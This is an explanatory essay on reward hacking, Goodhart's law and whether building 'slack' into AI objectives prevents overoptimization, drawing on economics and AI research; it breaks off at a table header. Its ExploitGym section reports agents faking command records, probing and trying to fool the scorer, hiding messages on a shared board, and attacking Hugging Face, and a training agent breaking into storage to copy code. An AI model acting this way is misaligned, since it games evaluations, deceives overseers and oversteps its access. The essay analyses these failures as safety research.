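# Building slack into AI objectives as protection against overoptimization

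## Overoptimization and the meanings of slack

Overoptimization means pushing a measurable stand-in for a goal past the point where further gains begin to harm the goal itself. In artificial intelligence, the stand-in is usually a numerical score that a program has been trained to raise. Slack is one proposed protection. In its broadest sense, it is any deliberate gap between what a system could get out of its objective or resources and what its designers require it to get, such as a target below the maximum, an unused reserve or a margin of safety. Economists, engineers and mathematicians used the word long before AI researchers did, but not all in the same sense, so a finding about slack in one field may not apply in another.

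### How a score comes to stand in for a goal

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure then adjusts the agent's policy to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The robot learns how to carry the mug by trying, without instructions.

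The robot's owner wants a clean house with everything in its place. This is the true value, but no sensor measures it, so the designer may instead reward the robot for reducing a proxy, visible clutter. The robot can then earn the full reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

Language models have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual sources of reward. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and combines many different preferences into one number. It can score an authoritative tone or neat formatting highly because raters did. An AI judge replaces the raters with another model and introduces that model's blind spots. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, are objective but inspect only the final result, so a lucky guess with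 invented reasoning gets the same reward as an honest derivation. In all these cases, the evaluator gives the same score to behaviours that the designer would rank far apart.

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that people turn into a target stops being a good measure. Early in training, the answers that score better usually are better. Wang and colleagues describe how stronger pressure moves the policy toward kinds of output that the evaluator rarely saw in training, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. The proxy and the true value rise together at first, but then the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, sometimes abruptly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) points to this pattern in two earlier sets of experiments. The pattern is common but not universal. In one of those sets,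 the experimenters deliberately wrote flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Whether a proxy fails this way depends on the kind of error it contains. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the earlier literature as agreeing that the gap between the proxy and the true value widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, so it can arise without bad intent.

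Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose, and researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the course. Skalse and colleagues give the idea an exact form. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

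J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from the first policy to the second then raises the score but makes the outcome worse. Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner asks only for the attic, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2 to the owner, while cleaning the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of policies exists. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but finding out when requires comparing the policies' scores with their values to the owner.

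Brittleness is a different failure, in which a policy performs well under the conditions its designers expected but fails badly when those conditions change slightly. This may happen even if the reward was exactly right. For example, a robot that has learned to turn as closely as possible around every corner may do just what its owner wants on a dry floor but skid into the wall on a wet one.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

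These problems have persisted as models have improved. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability to exploit. To prove it has succeeded, the agent must retrieve a piece of data called a "flag" from the target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate computing environments, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The test's makers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which they had not planned.

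The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that one agent concluded its task was impossible and began leaving notes for others as directory names in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task.

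The agents had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by another route. So they tried to fool the scorer rather than simply hand in the flag. They built easier copies of the target programs, faked records of their own commands, and planted trip-wires to learn how the grading ran. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. But OpenAI had never switched on any review of transcripts, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

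METR judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This was the primary motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the motives and the investigators did not check its work closely, so the exact figures are uncertain. OpenAI's technical report instead emphasizes agents looking for solutions to steal. METR's reading fits the sequence of events better, because the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

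OpenAI's report is more useful on where the behaviour came from. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on. After the incident, it also ran preliminary experiments comparing its plainer research set-up with the instructions and surrounding software used in its commercial products. The commercial set-up can cut the tendency to break into outside infrastructure to less than one percent of the level in the research set-up, but good behaviour that depends so heavily on the prompt is brittle.

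The case suggests that a modest target may not be enough to prevent overoptimization. Agents in ExploitGym either passed or failed, and were not asked to maximize a score on an open-ended scale. They still went to extraordinary lengths to reach this finite goal because, for many of them, the legitimate way to reach it was closed.

### Four things called slack

Organization theorists, following Richard Cyert and James March, use "slack" to mean the money, staff or time that a firm holds beyond what it needs to keep going. The AI counterpart is computing power, time or reasoning budget beyond what the task requires.

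In mathematics, slack is the room a plan leaves within a constraint. If a plan x has to satisfy g(x) ≤ b, the slack is b − g(x), and the constraint binds when the slack is zero. Suppose a delivery van has a weight limit of 1,000 kilograms and its driver works an eight-hour shift. If the shift runs out with 700 kilograms delivered, the weight limit has 300 kilograms of slack and the hours have none, so raising the weight limit would gain the firm nothing. *Another look at slack*, an essay from the web forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction with an old quip about the law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law constrains the rich but does not bind them, because they have houses. The essay describes three ways out of a binding constraint: having it removed, acquiring a buffer against it, or finding an option that goes around it. An AI system has slack in this sense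 when its trained policy meets a limit, say on energy use or risk, with room to spare.

The third meaning of slack is a willingness to accept less than the maximum. A satisficer takes an option that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level, and does not keep looking for the best one. In an AI system, this could be implemented with a reward that stops rising once the score reaches a target.

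Engineers and resilience researchers use "slack" in another sense, to mean the distance between normal operation and the point of failure. A bridge that can carry twice its expected load has this kind of slack, and so does a robot controller that keeps working when the robot is pushed harder than its designers expected.

These four meanings of slack can conflict. A limit on how far training may push a model protects the model only if it binds. If the policy stays well within the limit, the limit has slack in the mathematical sense and has no effect. Satisficing does not guarantee a margin either. A system that accepts the first plan to reach 95 percent may land on exactly 95, and the smallest disturbance then takes it below the standard. Demanding the widest margin that physics allows is itself a form of maximizing.

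Surplus resources were the least reassuring form of slack in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI varied how much reasoning the agents could do and found that models that could work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and end up on the message board. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has more time to stumble on things. But the result also fits with *Another look at slack*, which points out that more of a resource helps an agent only if it eases the binding constraint. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. More reasoning did not make these tasks solvable, but it gave the agents more time to look for a way around them.

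Evidence that one kind of slack helps is not evidence that the others do. For example, spare cash is a buffer, and even if firms that have it survive recessions better, an AI system with a capped reward might still game the cap.

### "Aligned AI Needs Slack"

*Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a short LessWrong post from 2022, suggests that slack might make AI safer. An aligned AI is one whose behaviour fits what people want. The post argues that an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world, has no slack at all because it pursues one thing to the exclusion of everything else. The state that its utility function ranks highest is a single point among infinitely many, and that point is probably a bad one because any precise goal is open to Goodhart's law. An agent with room to satisfice would instead be indifferent among a great many states. Some of those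 might be acceptable to humanity, and the agent would have no reason to deceive its makers because it would not care which of them it reached. The author called the idea half-baked and did not propose a way to formalize it.

Several commenters answered that this described a satisficer, which is correct but incomplete. Another objected that slack is different from modest ambition, because people with plenty of slack in their lives are often ambitious and resourceful, and use the extra room to pursue the goals they already have. That objection applies to slack as surplus resources, but it is weaker against the post's main idea, which is about slack in the objective.

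The most damaging reply considered a completely indifferent AI, one that assigns the value 3 to every possible world. Such an AI has no incentive to trick its creators and no incentive not to, so its behavior depends entirely on the tie-breaker, the code that picks one course of action from those rated equally good. Until somebody specifies that code, nobody can tell whether the outcome will be good. The post had shown that a wider set of acceptable states might contain some good ones, but it had given no reason to expect the agent to choose one of them.

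Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion formally. A constant reward is unhackable by their definition because no policy scores higher than another, and it is useless for the same reason. They also prove that if the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant. Unless the true reward is constant, such a proxy can therefore rule out hacking only by ranking all policies equally. This is a very strict standard, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe enough under limited optimization, a possibility on which most proposals for slack depend.

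A commenter suggested a milder version of the post's idea, which was to lower the precision with which an AI tracks what it cares about so that it would settle for a broader range of results. Suppose the cleaning robot's three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the robot counts each as 1. The lower precision does no harm here, because no plan that scores higher is worth less. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3). Skalse and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that leaving details out is safe as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that stays in. A designer who cannot measure the true value will often not know whether that condition holds.

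When the reward is equal across options, a trained network usually chooses between them based on habits left over from earlier training, rather than a tie-breaking rule that someone coded. The library-copying agent shows some of the habits that can result.

"Add some slack" is too vague for an engineer to follow, because different failures call for different kinds of slack. If a robot hides clutter under the table, its proxy is bad, and a wider safety margin on wet floors won't fix that. A robot that slips on wet floors may have a perfectly good proxy, and lowering its cleaning target won't necessarily keep it upright. Every kind of slack also sacrifices something, whether by leaving computing power idle, worsening results on tasks where the proxy was fine, or slowing the robot down. The designer has to decide which failure to guard against, which kind of slack to use, and how much performance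 to give up for it.

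## Satisficing and slack in firms

People and companies were settling for less than the maximum long before anyone suggested that AI systems should. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, an American economist who also helped found AI research, developed a theory of this behavior to explain how people choose when they cannot calculate the best option. A designer worried about overoptimization has a different problem, because an AI system may calculate very well but optimize the wrong measure. The research on firms is still relevant because it followed slack over decades in organizations that had money to lose.

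### Simon's rule for stopping

The decision-maker of classical economics knows every option and its possible outcomes, and ranks all the outcomes on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence of people making such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler scale with two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by an aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The decision-maker looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and, if options come up one at a time, takes the first that qualifies and stops searching.

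The word "all" makes this rule more cautious than the popular idea of satisficing. An option that would probably turn out well but could turn out badly fails the test. But the rule covers only outcomes the decision-maker has thought of.

Satisficing can take far less effort than optimizing. Simon tried it on two chess positions, where the next sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

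An appendix shows how the house seller should set the aspiration level if the seller knows the odds of every future offer. The seller should accept today's offer if it exceeds the average value of waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take the last one if they have refused the others. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should accept anything above $15,000. One day earlier, waiting is worth ½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250, which becomes the acceptance price. With this much information, the aspiration level is a tool for maximizing. Real sellers lack this information, so they start high, watch the offers and adjust. Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

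Simon admitted that the evidence for this was casual observation. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) provided better evidence by analysing the pricing of 628 used-car dealers. They found that 97 percent relied on a form of satisficing. Most dealers first priced a car in the middle of the range for comparable cars, then cut the price by about 3 percent if it had not sold after 24 days.

A companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), dealt with the surroundings in which such simple rules are enough. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts this among the most important parts of Simon's theory. Simon imagined an animal searching for food along branching paths. If a fraction p of the points on the paths holds food, each point leads to d others, the animal can see v moves ahead and it can survive H moves without eating, then its chance of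 starving is roughly

(1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v).

If food lies at one point in 10,000 and ten paths lead from each point, an animal that can see three moves ahead and go 100 moves without eating has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of starving before it finds food. It can survive on "good enough" without ranking its meals because food turns up often compared with how long it can wait, but the same rule would kill it in a harsher landscape.

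In all these examples, the decision-maker can recognize a satisfactory outcome, such as checkmate or a payment the seller can bank. A system that satisfices on a proxy offers a much weaker guarantee, because it stops at the first answer that looks good enough to the evaluator. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to satisfice. A decision-maker can look for a satisfactory solution to a realistic version of the problem, or for the optimum of a simplified version. Simon considered neither approach better in general. An AI system that maximizes a crude reward is taking the second approach, so by his account it already satisfices.

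Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are unknown. A designer who does not know how a proxy will fail is in the second situation.

### Cyert and March's firm

Richard Cyert and James March, who had worked with Simon, applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Economists had usually treated a firm as one decision-maker maximizing profit. Cyert and March argued that only individuals have goals, and that a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) explains that they bargain by offering one another money, authority, personal treatment and commitments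 about policy. A business-school dean, for example, might win over most of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. These policy commitments largely make up the firm's goals.

The promises often conflict, and nobody fully reconciles them. Cyert and March listed five typical goals: production, inventory, market share, sales and profit. Each has its own aspiration level and works as a separate constraint. Managers deal with whichever goal is in trouble rather than trading the goals off on a common scale. Such trade-offs would be difficult anyway because some goals have no common measure, as Augier (2009) points out in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*.

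Suppose a furniture maker's sales fall below target. The firm searches for a solution, starting close to the problem and to what it did last time, so the sales department offers a discount. Sales recover and the search stops. The discount then pushes profit below its own target, so the firm looks for ways to cut costs and postpones replacing a machine. Nobody computes the best combination of discounts and machinery. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, a later simulation study, calls this "problem-driven search".

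Cyert and March tested their theory on a department store by turning its pricing routines into a computer program. The program predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the penny. This is strong evidence that one store followed simple rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were good.

Organizational slack is the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to keep together its coalition of members, such as workers, suppliers and shareholders. Suzuki calls this the most straightforward and neutral definition available. For example, a firm might take in $100 million a year when its workers would stay for $60 million, its suppliers for $25 million and its shareholders for $5 million. The other $10 million is slack, which goes to wages above the going rate, comfortable budgets and generous dividends. If revenue falls to $93 million, managers can trim these extras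 and everybody stays. If the firm had taken in only the $90 million it needed, the same 7% fall would have forced it to pay some member too little, giving that member a reason to leave.

Slack also lets inconsistent goals coexist. With spare stock in the warehouse, the sales department can promise fast delivery while the factory sticks to long production runs of one model at a time. Until the stock runs out, the two departments don't have to settle which goal matters more.

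*To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?* (Sigerstad, 2004) tested whether carmakers and their suppliers build up slack in good years and spend it in bad ones. The richness of a firm's environment had little practical value for predicting whether its slack grew or shrank. The best predictor was the firm's own earlier pattern of slack. Some firms even added slack in lean times, for instance by hiring staff they feared would be unavailable later. A firm's slack can still absorb a shock, but its size may owe more to habit than to need.

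### Evidence on innovation and profit

*Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati, 1996) studied some 260 departments in the subsidiaries of two multinational companies. Nohria and Gulati asked managers how much output would fall if the department lost 10 percent of its staff's time, or 10 percent of its budget. A small expected drop meant the department had a lot of slack. They compared the answers with the value of the innovations each department had recently adopted.

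Nohria and Gulati found that innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. They argued that spare resources let people try projects with uncertain returns, but too much slack weakens the discipline to drop bad projects. The ratings came from managers at only two companies at one point in time, so the study is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it peaks, and it doesn't provide a percentage that designers of AI systems could copy.

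*Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies and found that firms with more slack tended to perform better financially. Some of this correlation probably runs the other way, because successful firms accumulate money. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (Carnes, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used a further meta-analysis to trace part of the link to competitive moves such as new products and price changes. Some of the benefit therefore came from firms using their reserves to do more, whereas people hope that slack in an AI objective will produce restraint.

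The kind of slack matters too. Researchers distinguish unabsorbed slack, such as cash, from absorbed slack, such as excess staff and overheads, which a firm cannot redeploy quickly. In a study of more than 1,500 Chinese state-owned firms, Justin Tan and Mike Peng (2003) found that unabsorbed slack was associated with better performance and absorbed slack with worse performance. *Modeling Organizational Slack*, which tested a new definition on 30 computer firms, called the concept ambiguous in both theory and measurement. Much of the disagreement between studies may come from this ambiguity, as Suzuki argues about the mixed results on innovation.

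### Slack as waste

Many economists took the same unused resources as a sign that someone was not doing their job. Harvey Leibenstein (1966) introduced the term "X-efficiency" for how close a firm comes to producing all it could from its inputs. One of his examples was two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years, labour productivity in one was nearly double that in the other. New managers then took over the weaker refinery and quickly improved it with the same workforce, so its slack had apparently protected nothing of value.

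Michael Jensen (1986) argued that managers' incentives can lead them to waste free cash flow, the money left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money paid out, but managers often prefer to keep it and build a larger company. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s, when companies with excess cash kept drilling even though the expected returns no longer covered the cost of capital. His remedy was debt, because a firm that owes interest has to pay out cash that its managers might otherwise waste.

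Cyert and March's supporters can reply that a reserve always looks like waste until a shock arrives. That reply has some force, but it would excuse any amount of slack. The inverted U suggests that each camp is right over a different range of slack. The two camps also agree that slack gives power to whoever controls it, so its value depends on what those people want. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes slack as hidden reserves that let people escape the constraints management places on them. Jensen would have accepted this description but objected to the practice.

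### Measured and unmeasured work

Slack can also take the form of a weaker incentive. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why an employer might want one even if every worker responds rationally to pay. In their model, an employer values several tasks but can measure only some of them. A bonus on a measured task makes the worker do more of it, and if the tasks compete for the worker's effort, the worker puts less into the unmeasured ones. Paying teachers according to test scores is the standard example.

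Consider a technician who repairs machines and then checks them for safety. The employer can count repairs but cannot observe the checking. Without a bonus, the technician spends two hours a day on each task. A bonus for repairs leads the technician to work longer days, but each extra hour of repairs takes half an hour away from checking. Both tasks are essential, so suppose a day's work is worth $100 times the hours of repairs times the hours of checking.

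| Bonus for repairs | Hours of repairs | Hours of checking | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | $400 |
| Small | 3 | 1.5 | $450 |
| Medium | 4 | 1 | $400 |
| Large | 6 | 0 | $0 |

The number of repairs rises down the table, but the value of the day peaks at the small bonus and then falls sharply. The employer also has to pay the bonus, which makes the larger ones even worse. If the employer could measure checking as well, a bonus on both tasks would remove the problem.

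Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who finds the tasks equally tiring and is willing to do some work without a bonus. With no bonus, this worker will divide the day as the employer asks. But even a tiny bonus on repairs makes it worthwhile to spend every hour on them, so when the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus is zero. Gibbons quotes Holmstrom's later judgment, after 25 years of work on incentives, that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives and sometimes should not pay for performance at all.

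### From firms to AI agents

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) apply this literature to AI by comparing companies with systems of agents built on language models. A contract shapes an employee's incentives, for example, much as a reward function shapes an agent's. They cite Cyert and March for the point that large organizations have more slack resources with which to adapt to change, then discuss the cost of monitoring and adapting a system of agents. Their argument about slack is by analogy, and they do not test agents with different amounts of it. They also warn that a system of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of a human organization.

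Their test of a good organizational principle also works against slack. A principle counts as constructive if it raises the expected value of a performance metric R above a baseline. The test would therefore reject a capped reward that lowers R slightly, even if the cap prevents a great deal of gaming that R fails to detect. For coding agents, they suggest giving the highest reward when the whole program runs successfully and reducing or skipping rewards for intermediate steps. This may produce more programs that run, but the technician's example suggests that qualities the run does not check, such as security or readability, could suffer.

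Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* uses Simon to make nearly the opposite argument, that AI can make organizations less rational by optimizing proxies very thoroughly. The argument is conceptual, but it draws on a well-documented case. A widely used American health-care algorithm chose patients for extra care according to their expected medical costs. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Jemielniak blames the substitution of cost for need. This shows a limit of slack, because an algorithm asked only to predict cost adequately would still have put the wrong patients at the top of the list.

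The comparison with firms has other weaknesses. Researchers often found slack in firms that no one had designed. Sigerstad reports an earlier summary of Cyert and March's view as "Slack is not planned", and disputes it, arguing that managers clearly make some of the choices. Either way, the slack came out of bargaining, under pressure from rivals and investors. Firms with far too little slack tended to fail, and owners or corporate raiders targeted those with far too much. An engineer who chooses a reward cap gets no such correction unless someone arranges a test.

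The people who use a firm's slack also have judgment. A department head with 10 percent of the budget to spare knows roughly what the company is for, can recognize an absurd project, and may be fired for a bad one. The rising part of Nohria and Gulati's curve depends on people like this. The agents in the ExploitGym incident also had spare reasoning time, and many used it to investigate the scorer.

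Firms and AI systems also differ in how they handle conflict between goals. When the furniture maker's discount hurts profit, the finance department complains, and this is how a neglected goal gets attention again. In an AI system, nobody plays this role for a goal that isn't measured. Designers can set thresholds on several rewards at once, but only for things they have thought to measure. It is also unclear whether AI systems should search for new options when they miss a target, as firms do, because people who miss their targets sometimes cheat.

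Simon also noticed that when a firm has slack, an observer can't predict its response from its circumstances alone. Slack is a buffer between the firm and its environment, so the observer also has to know how the firm makes decisions. A firm on the edge of bankruptcy has few choices, while a comfortable one has many. This applies at least as well to machines. The extreme case is an AI that is completely indifferent between its options, because its behaviour depends entirely on the rule it uses to break ties.

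The multitask model is the best candidate for transfer to AI because it requires only an agent that responds to rewards and a conflict between what the reward measures and what it leaves out, not office politics or human loyalty. Language models trained to pass unit tests often meet these conditions. The conflict may come from a limited reasoning budget or from tricks that pass the tests but directly damage the code, rather than from fatigue, as it can for a technician. If passing the tests and writing good code never conflict, weakening the reward only slows learning.

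The model also assumes that the worker does something useful without a bonus. The technician checks machines for two hours a day for no extra pay, and a smaller bonus helps by preserving those two hours. For an AI system, the equivalent is the habits it learned in earlier training, and a weaker reward would preserve the library-copying agent's bad habits along with any good ones.

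## When optimizing less gives a better result

The technician's employer did better with a small bonus than a large one because the repair count left out something that competed with repairs for the technician's time. Proxies can have other kinds of errors, and with some of these, optimizing less only loses value. A designer therefore needs to know what kind of error a proxy has before deciding whether slack will help.

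### Four kinds of error

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these errors into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It builds on *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a 2017 post in which Scott Garrabrant illustrated each kind with a basketball example and suggested remedies.

Regressional error comes from ordinary noise in a proxy. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because a coach who selects for height also selects for the gap between height and skill. Weaker selection does not help, because the tallest candidate is still the best choice if height is all the coach knows. The coach should expect that player to be less skilled than the height suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of error to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can correct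 for it with Bayes' rule.

Extremal error appears when the proxy reaches values far outside the range in which anyone checked it. Height helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or its relationship to the goal may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Weaker optimization is a remedy for both. Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it falls outside the familiar range.

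Causal error comes from acting on something that merely accompanies the goal, like taking up basketball in order to grow taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model may learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be long. A policy trained against it then writes longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant note that extreme interventions can do worse than moderate ones, so slack may limit the damage. But slack would still leave some padding, and the proper remedy is to check that raising the proxy raises the goal. According to Garrabrant, designers can recognise causal error because it disappears when they pick high scorers from existing options instead of acting to raise the score. If long answers are better in an existing collection but training for length brings no improvement, the error is probably causal.

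Adversarial error arises when another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy, as when aspiring players lie about their height. Garrabrant had no good remedy. One suggestion was to keep the measure secret, which may work against weak adversaries, but the ExploitGym agents put most of their effort into finding out how the scorer worked. Garrabrant also suggested the opposite of slack, choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything, but warned that this was not a good plan. Slack may help a little, because an adversary can rig a few extreme options more easily than all the ordinary ones.

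### What a proxy leaves out

Many proxies measure one thing accurately and ignore the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a machine maximizes such a proxy. In their model, the state of the world is a list of features that people care about, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a minimum value. Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses more of them. The proxy depends on only some of the features and increases with each of them.

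They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose one missing feature, say beauty, were still above its floor. The machine could lower beauty slightly without affecting its score, then raise the score by spending the freed resources on happiness. Since a higher score was still possible, the machine would not have settled there.

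This result does not yet show harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may still be optimal, since the missing features might matter very little. To show harm, they add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the states that reach it and that resources allow, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided the floor of some missing feature is low enough.

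Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the theorem about floors but rejects compactness as the explanation of harm. Neth's example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and resources allow only states where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the machine ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, the machine has made it worse.

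The total starts to fall only late in the process. Suppose the machine starts at (3, 3) and first uses up the spare resources without changing y. This raises x to about 3.58 and the total to 6.58, close to the best possible. After that, every increase in x reduces y. At (4, 2) the total is back to 6, and it then falls to 4.25 while x rises by only another 0.25. A machine that stopped early would have done a lot of good, although x alone doesn't show where to stop.

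Compactness holds in this example, but Neth shows that it is too weak to guarantee harm. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, maximizing x still raises the total slightly, to 4.25, because the floor on y limits the loss. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of true value that has a lowest possible level, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the example, Neth squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function that preserves the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but maximizing x does the same damage as before.

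Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one missing feature above its floor. The machine drives all the missing features to their floors, so it cannot reach any of these states. Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its floor today, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than doing nothing.

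Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both hold from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 has a total above 4.25. From (2, 2), only Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance is more useful to a designer, who can ask what the proxy omits, how much of it people have now, and whether they would accept losing all of it. For example, a robot tidying a comfortable home could do more damage than one clearing a derelict building.

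Neth also measures the loss from maximizing x instead of x + y, which is about 2.4 units of true value in the example. If the designer could measure beauty by giving up less than that, fixing the proxy would be better than optimizing the bad one less strongly.

These results describe where the machine ends up if it runs long enough, but not how quickly it gets there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by limiting the agent's capabilities instead of its time. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But for any smaller amount of information, there is a proxy that an agent can maximize to improve on the present, if its capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

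### Neth's doubts about "chill optimization"

The obvious response is to maximize a proxy only until things start getting worse, then build a better proxy and repeat. Neth calls this "chill optimization", and it resembles the early stopping that engineers use in training. The designer needs only a sense of whether life is getting better or worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine can reach the best state if people keep changing the proxy to suit current conditions. Their method requires much more knowledge, because people must know how much each feature matters in every state, and anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy.

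Neth doubts that people can reliably notice when optimization starts doing harm and then stop it. If true value depends on things nobody can measure, a decline may go unnoticed, and some harms appear only after a delay. People may also misread the cause of a change. A natural disaster could lower true value even though the machine is helping, and lucky events could hide damage the machine is causing. Institutions sometimes have legal reasons to keep using a failing measure, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth still considers the shutdown problem easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

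Even when this strategy works, it does not guarantee an improvement, because true value may fall from the first step. It limits the loss to whatever happens before somebody notices. In the two-feature example, an observer who notices at (4, 2) has lost nothing compared with the start, but one who reacts slightly later loses a great deal.

### Random error and rare exploits

When a proxy's error is random, stopping optimization early can be a mistake. A simple example is best-of-n, in which a system draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the true value of an answer follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any score is then true value and half is error. The winner of 1,000 draws has an average score of about 4.58 and an average true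 value of about 2.29, while the winner of 10 draws has an average true value of only about 1.09. As n rises, the winner's score overstates its true value by a growing amount, but the true value still increases on average.

Now suppose one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, such as a program that tricks its tests, with a huge score but a true value of 0. If any of the n answers is an exploit, it gets chosen. The chance of this is 1 − 0.999^n.

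| Answers drawn | True value without exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | True value with exploits |
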